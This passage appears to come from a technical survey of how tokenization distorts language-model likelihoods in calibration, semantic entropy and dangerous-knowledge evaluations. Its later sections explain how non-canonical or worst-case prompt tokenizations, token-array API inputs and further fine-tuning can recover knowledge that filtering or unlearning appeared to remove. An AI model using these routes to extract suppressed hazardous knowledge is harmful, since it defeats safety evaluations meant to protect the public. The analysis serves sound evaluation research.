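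Calibration then compares the chosen number with whether the answer is correct. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) stress in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that this number is a different quantity from the probability that the answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, credited to the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number in that range at random, it will be right about 75% of the time, but the probability of any particular answer is only 1%.

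For the narrower question of what the model will write, the marginal is right by construction. Under the sampling settings in use, each output decodes to the text $s$ with probability $p_{\text{marg}}(s\mid x)$. If $n_s$ of $N$ outputs read $s$, the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{n_s}{N}\;\to\;p_{\text{marg}}(s\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{can}}(s\mid x)}{\text{canonical share}}$$

An answer with a canonical probability of 0.30 and a canonical share of 0.474 (Gemma's figure for "tongueless") will appear in 63% of outputs. The canonical score is this frequency multiplied by the canonical share, so it underestimates how often the model gives the answer. The frequency does not show whether the answer is true, since a model can write a falsehood 63% of the time.

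### Answers from a fixed list

With a list of options, evaluators usually rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If option $i$ has canonical probability $p_i$ and a marginal gap of $G_i$ bits, its rescaled string-level confidence is

$$c_i=\frac{p_i\,2^{G_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,2^{G_j}}$$

A gap that is the same for all the options cancels when they are compared, however large it is. The table shows the effect of different canonical shares in the earlier example of a reversal, where two answers had canonical probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04.

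| Canonical share of first answer | Canonical share of second answer | Confidence in first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.474 | 0.474 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.474 | 1 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.474 | 42% |

The top-ranked answer changes only in the last row, but confidence changes in each of the last three. Calibration is therefore more sensitive than accuracy to unequal gaps.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice in full. They thought it helped that each letter was a single token. They also considered it crucial for the prompt to include the options, because without them the model might divide its probability between answers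 such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

In one study, models trained further with human feedback looked badly calibrated at the normal temperature. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the network's outputs by 2.5 before the softmax, evened out the probabilities and largely fixed the problem on three tests. With longer answers, the same adjustment would also move probability towards non-canonical tokens, so a gap measured at the normal temperature would no longer apply.

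*Mind the Gap* comes closest to measuring the effect of tokenization on ECE. Putting the space before the answer letter in the same token as the letter, instead of at the end of the prompt, reduced Gemma 3 4B's ECE from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's from 2.6 to 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's ECE rose from 3.9 to 4.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. With numbered options, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 1.94 either way, because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit.

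This is an effect of the prompt boundary, not a comparison of canonical and marginal scores. A string-level score would add the probability of the joined token to the probability of a separate space followed by the letter. The separate space is presumably rare after "Answer:", so the sum should be close to the joined-token score, which was usually the better calibrated.

Some methods calculate a model's stated confidence from a fixed list of tokens. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that, once the model has written "0.", rescales the probabilities of the ten digit tokens to sum to 1 and uses them to average the values the digits stand for. If the vocabulary has "75" as a single token, this method would leave out some of the probability of answers that begin with "0.7".

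### Free-text answers

If confidence is the raw probability of an answer the model wrote, none of the difference between the canonical tokenization's probability and the string's total probability cancels. For example, if the canonical tokenization has a probability of 0.60 and accounts for 0.99 of the string's total probability, that total is 0.606.

For a given prompt, the correction to any single answer can't exceed the chance of a non-canonical output, because that chance is the sum of the differences between marginal and canonical probability over every possible text. As long as answers stay in their bins, the ECE can't change by more than the average correction. Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical rates below 1% when models rephrased short English texts, so for English answers of that kind the ECE should change by less than one percentage point. For Qwen's Turkish translations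 the rate was 44%, which makes the limit too loose to be of much use.

Summing over tokenizations always raises confidence, which may make calibration worse. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are already overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks. In the earlier example with an ECE of 0.08, if the canonical tokenization held 95% of each answer's probability, summing would raise the two confidence levels to 0.947 and 0.632. This would bring the less confident group closer to its accuracy but move the more confident group further from its own, and the ECE would rise to 0.096. A lower ECE for the canonical score would not show that it is the better estimate of a text's probability, because the probability it leaves out can offset the model's overconfidence.

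Summing over different wordings of an answer usually changes its probability far more than summing over different tokenizations. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, and their combined probability of 0.9 is 1.8 times that of "Paris" alone. If the canonical tokenization accounts for 0.99 of a string's probability, including the other tokenizations raises the figure by a factor of only 1.01.

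Kuhn and colleagues concluded that computing a Brier score for free text is infeasible because it would require the total probability of every way to phrase the right answer, so they used AUROC instead. A gap that raises every score by the same factor doesn't affect AUROC, but a gap that varies between answers can. The canonical score penalizes answers with rare words. If those answers are wrong more often than others, the penalty could even improve the ranking, though this is a guess that would be easy to check.

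### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a test for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the model would give a different one on another try. The program samples about ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The program then computes the entropy of the groups:

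$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\ln P(c\mid x),\qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{t\text{ means }c}p(t\mid x)$$

In the Paris example, entropy is 0.94 over the three texts and 0.33 over the two meanings. The sum is over token sequences, so by definition it includes every tokenization of every wording.

The simplest version, discrete semantic entropy, counts answers and needs no probabilities. Suppose ten samples contain "It's Paris" seven times, six in its canonical tokenization and one in another; "Paris" twice; and "London" once. Decoding makes the seven copies of "It's Paris" identical before the program compares meanings, and grouping by meaning then gives nine answers for Paris and one for London. With more samples, each group's share approaches its full string-level probability.

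The standard version weights each sampled sequence by its probability and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Tokenizations that the model did not produce add nothing to an answer's total, though if the weights were raw probabilities, rescaling would cancel any omission that reduced every total by the same proportion. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log probability per token, so the weights are no longer the probability of any event. They admit that this choice has little theoretical justification. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the judge with distances between numerical representations of the answers, but it still adds up the probabilities of the sampled sequences.

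The 2023 estimator had a different flaw. It averaged the negative log probabilities of the groups with equal weight. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that this is correct only if the groups themselves are sampled in proportion to their probability. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability. For Paris and London, equal weighting would give (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20 instead of 0.33.

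Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences. The discrete version, which counts texts instead of using their sequence probabilities, did about as well as the standard one. Since only the counts include all tokenizations of a text, this suggests that tokenization made little difference, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

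Grouping answers by meaning requires judging whether they mean the same thing, while summing over tokenizations does not. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. The method also misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

Entropy is also not a confidence score that an evaluator can compare with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to such a score by sampling 30 answers per question and training a model to predict the share that were correct. The grader evaluates the text of each answer, so that share covers all tokenizations and every wording the grader accepts. The predictions were very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in training, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

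### Confidence after written reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, so the probability of the final answer is conditional on that particular reasoning. Ma and colleagues measured how this affects calibration in five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.62, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. Once the model has written a faulty derivation, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong number that the derivation produces.

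Including other tokenizations can add almost nothing to a confidence of 97%, and the small increase makes calibration slightly worse. To get the probability of the answer given only the question, an evaluator would have to sum over all possible lines of reasoning. The simplest way to estimate that sum is to sample many of them and count the final answers.

Averages over the whole output had a lower ECE than averages over the answer tokens in every combination of model and dataset, apparently because probabilities drift slightly lower during reasoning that ends in a mistake. On the hardest dataset, Llama's ECE fell to 0.46 with the plain average and 0.32 with the geometric mean. Like the weights in semantic entropy, these averages are useful signals but not the probability of a text.

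An evaluator with some labelled answers can also correct the scores. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy, and it reduced the ECE of 0.62 to 0.06. The curve would correct for any gap that raised all the scores by the same factor, so only differences in the gap between answers could still matter. The evaluator has to fit the curve to the score they will use. Ma and colleagues found that a curve fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's ECE by 0.46 on the same dataset. Similarly, a curve fitted to canonical scores may not suit marginal ones.

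### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared calibration error under canonical and marginal scores. Geh and colleagues rescaled both canonical and non-canonical probabilities over the answer options, which is most of what such a comparison requires, but reported only accuracy. An evaluator could score the same questions twice with one open model, first using the canonical probability and then the lower bound of Pohl and colleagues with the canonical term included, and compare the two ECEs on identical bins. The test should cover both rescaled options and raw free-text probabilities. It should also include drug names and Turkish as well as everyday English, where a null result would be unsurprising.

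## Perplexity as a check for dangerous knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to know about biological weapons can filter the subject out of the training data or use unlearning to remove the knowledge from the finished model. Someone then has to check whether the method worked, and computing likelihoods is an easy way to do so. Low perplexity on technical text about the subject, or a high likelihood for correct answers to questions about it, is treated as a sign that the model has the knowledge, while high perplexity after filtering or unlearning is treated as a sign that it doesn't.

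At a fixed cut-off, a model that would be flagged using the string-level score can pass using the canonical score, but the reverse cannot happen. Wrongly passing a model is the more dangerous error in this check.

### Filtered training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. All the models had the same architecture and tokenizer.

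The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark that uses relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the benchmark in cloze form, with a correction for length, and in letter form. They removed questions from the letter version if three other models could guess the answer from the options alone.

| Model | Cloze (1,076 questions) | Letters (868 questions) |
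|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Strictest filter | 24.4% | 35.4% |
| Three milder filters | 25.2% to 26.8% | 34.0% to 36.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Tokenization is unlikely to explain the fall in the cloze scores. To bring the most strictly filtered model back up to 36.3%, summing over tokenizations would have to turn a net 128 wrong answers into right ones. Scores also fell by 6 to 9 points in letter form, where other tokenizations hardly matter. But the filtered models still beat guessing by about 10 points in that form, so a chance-level cloze score doesn't prove that they know nothing about the subject. (They may also have learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.)

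In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical articles, with biology articles and non-medical papers as controls. They trained some models on data without the medical documents. For others, they used a program to find individual medical tokens, then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or left them readable without training the model to predict them (loss masking).

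Rathi and Radford converted loss on medical text into the training computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For their largest model, an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computation when the filter replaced medical tokens, and about 1/30 when it removed whole documents. This conversion turns small differences in loss into large factors. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of computation (an assumed value), a marginal gap of 2% of the filtered model's loss would reduce the factor of 7,000 to about 4,700, and the filter would still look very effective.

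Rathi and Radford warn that loss is a somewhat privileged measure for loss masking, because masking directly changes how the model learns to predict the masked tokens. Tokenization raises the same concern. Loss masking withholds training on the canonical tokens of a medical word, but the model still learns to predict many of the shorter tokens that could spell it, because they are common in other text. The marginal gap on medical words may therefore grow, though nobody seems to have tested this. Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored around chance, which makes it much more likely that the rise in loss reflected missing knowledge.

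### Likelihood and usable knowledge

Most of the words in a technical passage are not technical, so its perplexity depends heavily on how well the model predicts ordinary English. Suppose two models read a 100-token passage about fossil amphibians, in which 10 tokens require knowledge of the subject. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | 90 ordinary tokens | 10 specialist tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
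| Knows the subject | 3 bits each | 4 bits each | 310 bits |
| Doesn't know it, but writes better English | 2.3 bits each | 10 bits each | 307 bits |

A model that doesn't know the subject can have lower perplexity than one that does. Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by removing unrelated tokens from their test texts. Cloze questions also reduce it because they score only the answer.

A model can also have high perplexity on a subject and still retain knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. The RMU model started with a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so an evaluator who ranked the methods by loss alone would have put RMU first. But when they trained these models further on medical text, the RMU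 model needed the least data to return to the unfiltered model's level, about one thirteenth as much as the model with medical tokens replaced.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. But the filtered models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A likelihood computed without such a passage measures only what the model has stored.

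Summing over every tokenization would not fix these problems. They arise when the evaluator uses a text's probability to infer what someone could do with the model, and they are probably larger than the error from scoring only the canonical tokenization.

### Rare technical names

The marginal gap should be largest on the names of organisms, compounds and techniques, because a few rare words account for much of the gap in ordinary text, and technical names are rare, long and often full of digits and hyphens. This is an inference, since the gap was measured on encyclopedia articles, tweets and similar text rather than hazardous material.

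Filtering probably makes the gap on these names larger. O'Brien and colleagues built their list from scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text, so their filter removes many of the examples from which a model would learn how the tokenizer splits such names. Suppose a developer filters out text about fossil amphibians, and the canonical score for "temnospondyls" rises from 20 bits to 30. If the canonical share also falls from 0.9 to 0.474, the marginal score rises from 19.8 bits to 28.9. The 10-bit rise in the canonical score then overstates the filter's effect by about 0.9 bits.

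An error of this size makes little difference in a long passage. Five different words with a share of 0.474 add 5.4 bits to the gap of a 1,000-character text, which might take 1,000 bits in total, so the difference is about 0.5%. In a cloze answer that consists of one such word and takes 12 bits, the same share makes a difference of 9%. Evaluators therefore have the most reason to compute the marginal for cloze answers, which are also short enough that computing it takes little time.

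### Genomes

Some biological models process DNA, which is written in four letters, A, C, G and T, each standing for a chemical unit called a base. Evo 2, one of the best-known, uses one token per base. Every sequence therefore has exactly one tokenization, so its canonical probability is the probability of the sequence and the marginal gap is zero.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data, then used perplexity on such viruses as one of several risk checks. Wei and colleagues include a similar check in their own benchmark, with about 10 million sequences from viruses found in humans. They also found that further training can undo some of the effect of excluding this data, so high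 perplexity in the released model does not mean that every model derived from it will have high perplexity too.

Even without a marginal gap, likelihood can be a poor guide to what a genomic model can do. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models on viral genomes and reported likelihoods for the generative ones in bits per base, where lower is better and a model that gives all four bases equal probability scores 2. On short genome sequences, the largest Evo 2 model averaged 1.90 and GenomeOcean-4B averaged 2.23, which is worse than guessing. But GenomeOcean had learned more about viruses than one would infer from its likelihood. When the models' internal representations were used to classify viruses from unfamiliar genera, GenomeOcean scored 71.5 out of 100 and Evo 2 scored 58.5. GenomeOcean's training data covered a wide range of viruses, while Evo 2's included mainly viruses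 that infect bacteria.

When Evo 2 completed short protein-coding sequences, only 1.4% of the results passed a basic check for an intact reading frame with no early stop signal, so the lower score didn't mean that it could write working genes either.

GenomeOcean uses byte-pair encoding, so its tokens can cover several bases and a sequence has many tokenizations. This can push a canonical score above 2 bits per base. For example, a vocabulary might contain the four single bases and all 16 pairs, with a tokenizer that uses pairs wherever it can. A model that guesses uniformly among these 20 tokens would score 4.32 bits per pair, or 2.16 bits per base.

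To sum over tokenizations, let $f(n)$ be the total probability of all the ways to spell a particular sequence of $n$ bases, ignoring the end marker. The last token covers either one base or two, so

$$f(n)=\frac{f(n-1)+f(n-2)}{20}$$

As the sequence gets longer, the ratio of $f(n)$ to $f(n-1)$ approaches 1/4, so the marginal score approaches 2 bits per base, the correct value for a random guess. Over 1,000 bases, the canonical score is off by about 160 bits.

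A trained model learns which tokenization is likely, so its gap should be much smaller than in this example. Some of GenomeOcean's excess over 2 bits could come from the missing tokenizations, but Ye and colleagues did not establish the cause. A comparison in bits per base still sets Evo 2's complete probability against a GenomeOcean probability that omits those tokenizations.

Longer tokens don't always cause this problem. If every token in the vocabulary covers exactly six bases, each sequence it can encode has only one tokenization.

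### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Per-token perplexity has a different unit for each tokenizer, and Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on Wikipedia articles in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They took Llama 3's token count as the standard. If another model has perplexity $\mathrm{PPL}_B$ over $n_B$ tokens and Llama 3 uses $n_A$ tokens, the adjusted perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

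The adjustment spreads the model's total loss over Llama 3's number of tokens. It changed the order of both pairs in this table.

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Adjusted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |

Bits per byte would rank the models the same way as the adjusted perplexities, since both compare the models' total losses on the same text. Both measures put the models on a common unit, but they use only the canonical tokenization and so leave out the probability of the text's other tokenizations.

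For these pairs, the choice of unit matters more than summing over tokenizations. Mixtral uses 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3, while GPT-2's marginal gap on Wikipedia was about 0.45% of its log-likelihood. After adjusting for token counts, Llama leads Qwen by 1.8% in total loss and Gemma leads Mixtral by 1.1%, so summing over tokenizations probably wouldn't reverse either result. Leads this small are less reliable on technical text, because average gaps on unfamiliar text can reach 2% and differ widely between models.

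### The effect of the vocabulary

A model's vocabulary also affects the probabilities it learns. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how much more probable a string becomes when it has its own token. They couldn't simply compare strings with and without their own token, because tokenizers give tokens to the most frequent strings.

Lesci and colleagues used the fact that byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the last tokens added and the first ones left out are about equally common, but the tokenizer encodes the former as one token and the latter as two. They continued the list past the limit, measured the average log probability of strings on both sides, and looked for a jump at the limit, a method called regression discontinuity.

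In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log probability of −7.72 nats, compared with an estimated −10.60 for the same strings without their own tokens. The difference of 2.88 nats is a factor of about 17 in probability. For models with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. It didn't shrink with further training, even in the largest models, although a perfect model would show no difference. The experiments used English text and models far smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect in a current model is unknown.

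Summing over tokenizations should not undo this effect, though Lesci and colleagues did not test that. For the missing tokenizations to account for a factor of 17, the canonical tokenization would have to hold only about 6% of the two-token version's probability. In GPT-2's results on Wikipedia, the canonical share appeared to be below 50% for fewer than 1% of words. The rest of the difference comes from what the model learned in training.

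The effect could be large enough to distort a comparison between models. Suppose a 600-byte passage contains ten technical names, and one model has a single token for each name while another splits each into two. If having a single token raises the log-likelihood of each name by 1 nat, the first model gains 14.4 bits over the ten names. If the whole passage takes 540 bits, that is a 2.7% advantage, which is larger than Llama's lead over Qwen. The first model is more likely to write those names, which matters if the concern is what the model will output, but this isn't evidence that it knows more about the subject.

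### Cut-offs, controls and before-and-after comparisons

A comparison of one model before and after unlearning, or of two models that differ only in filtering, avoids most of these problems. The tokenizer, the text and the unit stay the same, and so does the advantage of having a token for a particular name. Control text then shows whether the model got worse at the subject or at everything. If $\Delta L$ and $\Delta G$ are the changes in the canonical log score and the marginal gap, $s$ is the technical text and $c$ the control text, the string-level effect on the subject is

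$$\big[\Delta L(s)-\Delta L(c)\big]+\big[\Delta G(s)-\Delta G(c)\big]$$

The usual score gives only the first bracket. In the "temnospondyls" example, if the control text doesn't change, the brackets are −10 and +0.9 bits. Control text can't correct for the missing second bracket if filtering changes the gap only on the filtered subject. For short answers, the evaluator can estimate the second bracket by computing Pohl and colleagues' lower bound for both models, but the estimate will be wrong if the bound leaves out more of the sum for one model than for the other.

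An absolute perplexity cut-off is much weaker evidence. No single perplexity separates models that know a subject from models that don't, because perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the style of the text and the model's general ability. A cut-off chosen for one model can be too lenient for another whose tokenizer splits technical names more finely. Evaluators can use control text to set a separate cut-off for each model, but a general model and a specialist model may still differ in how well they handle technical prose.

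Rankings across model families are also unreliable, even with cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave their WMDP-Bio questions to Google's Gemma 3 4B. It scored 36.2% on the cloze version, almost the same as their unfiltered model's 36.3%. When the models answered by letter, Gemma led 52.4% to 43.2%. They did not test whether the difference came from tokenization, practice with multiple-choice questions or something else. An evaluator with only the cloze scores would have concluded that the two models knew about the same amount.

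## Knowledge that depends on how the prompt is tokenized

A model may almost never give an answer when a question is tokenized in the usual way, yet give it readily when the same question is split into different tokens. Summing the answer's probability over its possible tokenizations doesn't reveal this, because the sum is computed for only one tokenization of the question.

### Averages and the worst case

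Let $t$ be a tokenization of the prompt $x$, and let $p(y\mid t)$ be the total probability of the answer text $y$ after $t$. An evaluator who conditions on the prompt's characters has to average over its tokenizations. Vieira and colleagues show that the correct weight for each one is its share of the prompt's probability. If a token always ends where the prompt does, the string-level probability of the answer is

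$$p_{\text{str}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\text{ decodes to }x}w(t)\,p(y\mid t),\qquad w(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{t'\text{ decodes to }x}p(t')}$$

Rare tokenizations therefore count for almost nothing. "Hello, world" has 78 tokenizations under GPT-2, and the canonical one has nearly all the weight. In the following example, a prompt has only three tokenizations. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tokenization of the prompt | Weight | Probability of the answer |
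|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.000999 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.000001 | 0.9 |

The canonical score is 0.1% and the string-level score is 0.1002%. A test that passes models scoring below 1% would pass this model on both scores, although someone who could enter the third tokenization of the prompt would get the answer nine times out of ten.

To detect this, an evaluator needs the worst case over tokenizations:

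$$p_{\text{max}}(y\mid x)=\max_{t\text{ decodes to }x}p(y\mid t)$$

In this example, the worst-case score is 0.9, the highest under any tokenization of the prompt. It can never be lower than the canonical score, which is one of the scores compared, or the string-level score, which is a weighted average of them. In a test of reliability, the worst case is instead the tokenization that lowers the right answer's score the most. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, define this worst case as the largest change in output that any tokenization within a fixed distance can cause, averaged over inputs.

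Their results show that accuracy with the worst tokenizations can be far below the average. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words has the most n's. It got 94.0% right with canonical tokenization, about 64% with random tokenizations, and 6.1% with the worst tokenizations that a search could find. Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to token boundaries, though. On six general benchmarks, random tokenizations lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by between 2 and 7 points.

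The worst case is hard to establish because a long prompt has too many tokenizations to try them all. A search gives only a lower bound on $p_{\text{max}}$, so failing to elicit the knowledge doesn't show that no tokenization would. Ruling out the knowledge would require an upper bound. Steger and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change in a model's output, but only for a network with a single layer.

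A search over tokenizations can also find the right answer by chance. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently under each of ten tokenizations, will be right at least once 94% of the time. The evaluator should therefore run the same search on a model that never saw the facts, and count only the success rate above that model's as evidence of knowledge.

### When a safety claim needs the worst case

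The worst case matters if people who want the answer can choose the input tokens, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. A claim that nobody can extract particular knowledge from such a model has to hold for every tokenization. It also has to hold after further training, which restored suppressed knowledge in the experiments on filtering and unlearning described earlier.

If a service accepts only text and tokenizes it canonically, its users can't enter the third tokenization in the example. They can misspell or reword the question, but that produces a different string, which an evaluator can test with the service's own tokenizer.

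Some hosted models accept prompts that are already tokenized. OpenAI's completions interface, whose documentation lists three older models, accepts an array of tokens as a prompt, as does Fireworks AI's *POST /completions*. A researcher can therefore choose the tokenization without public weights, as long as the interface accepts tokens.

A model can also receive unusual tokenizations by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that developers sometimes prune or replace a tokenizer after training. The new canonical tokenization may then be rare or absent in the model's training data, so an evaluator should repeat any test run with the old tokenizer.

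### How much accuracy models keep

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reading, using non-canonical tokenizations of the prompts. One version of each prompt split its canonical tokens at random into smaller ones, and another split the whole text into single characters. The table shows the average share of its performance with canonical tokenization that each model kept.

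| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short written answers, Qwen and OLMo both scored 70.0% with canonically tokenized prompts. With prompts tokenized into single characters, Qwen fell to 66.2% and OLMo to 35.2%. Accuracy on canonical prompts therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on its tokenizer.

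The averages overstate how much performance the weaker models keep, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. On easy science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. That counts as keeping 43% of its performance, but guessing among four options would score 25%.

Non-canonical prompts improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. The model solved 36.5% of addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers grouped this way, and 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas. Splitting the prompt into characters also raised its accuracy at identifying what a piece of code does, from 68.6% to 82.9%. The canonical prompts considerably understated these abilities, even though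 nobody had tried to remove them.

### Differences between languages

Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in 27 languages on six tasks. They sampled from all tokenizations of a prompt, including those that move the boundaries between canonical tokens. The table gives the average relative loss of accuracy.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
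| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Accuracy was comparatively stable in English, while Basque, Dutch and Hungarian lost more accuracy. Longer input explains only part of the loss. On translated science questions, Ghosh and Jyothi also tried tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one, and accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. It barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French. Robustness in English is therefore weak evidence of robustness in other languages.

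Larger models did somewhat better. On mathematics problems, the loss under random tokenization fell from 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 16.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

For some languages, a tokenizer allows few alternative tokenizations to test. Ghosh and Jyothi found that many Armenian sentences have only one tokenization under Qwen3's tokenizer, so their canonical, string-level and worst-case scores are identical. In Gujarati, Qwen3's canonical tokenization is already close to single characters, and splitting the prompt completely lowered accuracy only from 54.3% to 52.8%. Gemma's vocabulary has longer Gujarati tokens and allows far more tokenizations, and the same splitting lowered Gemma's accuracy from 60.8% to 50.3%.

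### Why unfamiliar tokenizations work at all

Models seem to reassemble the usual, or canonical, tokens internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into characters and compared each model's internal state at each character with the vectors that represent whole tokens. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5 7B between 51% and 55%.

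Yang and colleagues subtracted these recovered tokens from the models' internal states to find out whether the models use them. Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started in the late ones. Blocking the flow of information between characters of the same token in early layers also reduced token recovery and accuracy.

The amount of recovery doesn't explain the differences between model families. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy, compared with 31 to 36 for Llama. Timing may matter more, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers.

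A base model can understand a prompt with an unusual tokenization and still answer it badly. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat words that had been given non-canonical tokenizations. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 92.0%. Base models fail to continue such text fluently, as described earlier, apparently because they imitate the misspellings they perceive in it. Models answered fluently only after instruction tuning in a format that marked the instruction and the response as separate turns. If a base model writes nonsense after an unusual tokenization, an evaluator therefore can't conclude that it lacks the knowledge.

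### Training on varied tokenizations

A developer can make a model less dependent on one tokenization by varying the tokenization during training. *Subword Regularization* (2018) introduced the idea for machine translation, sampling a new split each time a text appears in training. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) adapted it to byte-pair encoding by randomly skipping merges, usually with a probability of 0.1. In the toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, skipping the merge of "lo" and "w" can split "lower" into [lo, w, er·] instead of [low, er·]. After training, the tokenizer goes back to applying every merge.

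*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that also works on models that have already been trained. The method tokenizes the text as usual and then splits randomly chosen tokens in two. A small model trained this way on addition reached near-perfect accuracy with four different tokenizations of the questions, three of which it had not seen in training. A model trained only on single characters scored near zero on the other tokenizations.

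This kind of training can also improve worst-case accuracy. When Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama model on randomly sampled tokenizations, its accuracy under the worst tokenizations they found rose from 6.1% to 69.6%, while its accuracy on canonical prompts stayed about the same. But they trained and tested on the same kind of question, so the gain may not extend to the model's other knowledge.

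In a broader test with less encouraging results, Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, using 30 differently tokenized copies of each, and tested it in all the languages in their study. Accuracy under random tokenization rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Training instead on 30 identical, canonically tokenized copies raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from repetition. The relative loss in accuracy compared with canonical prompts stayed at about 8.6%.

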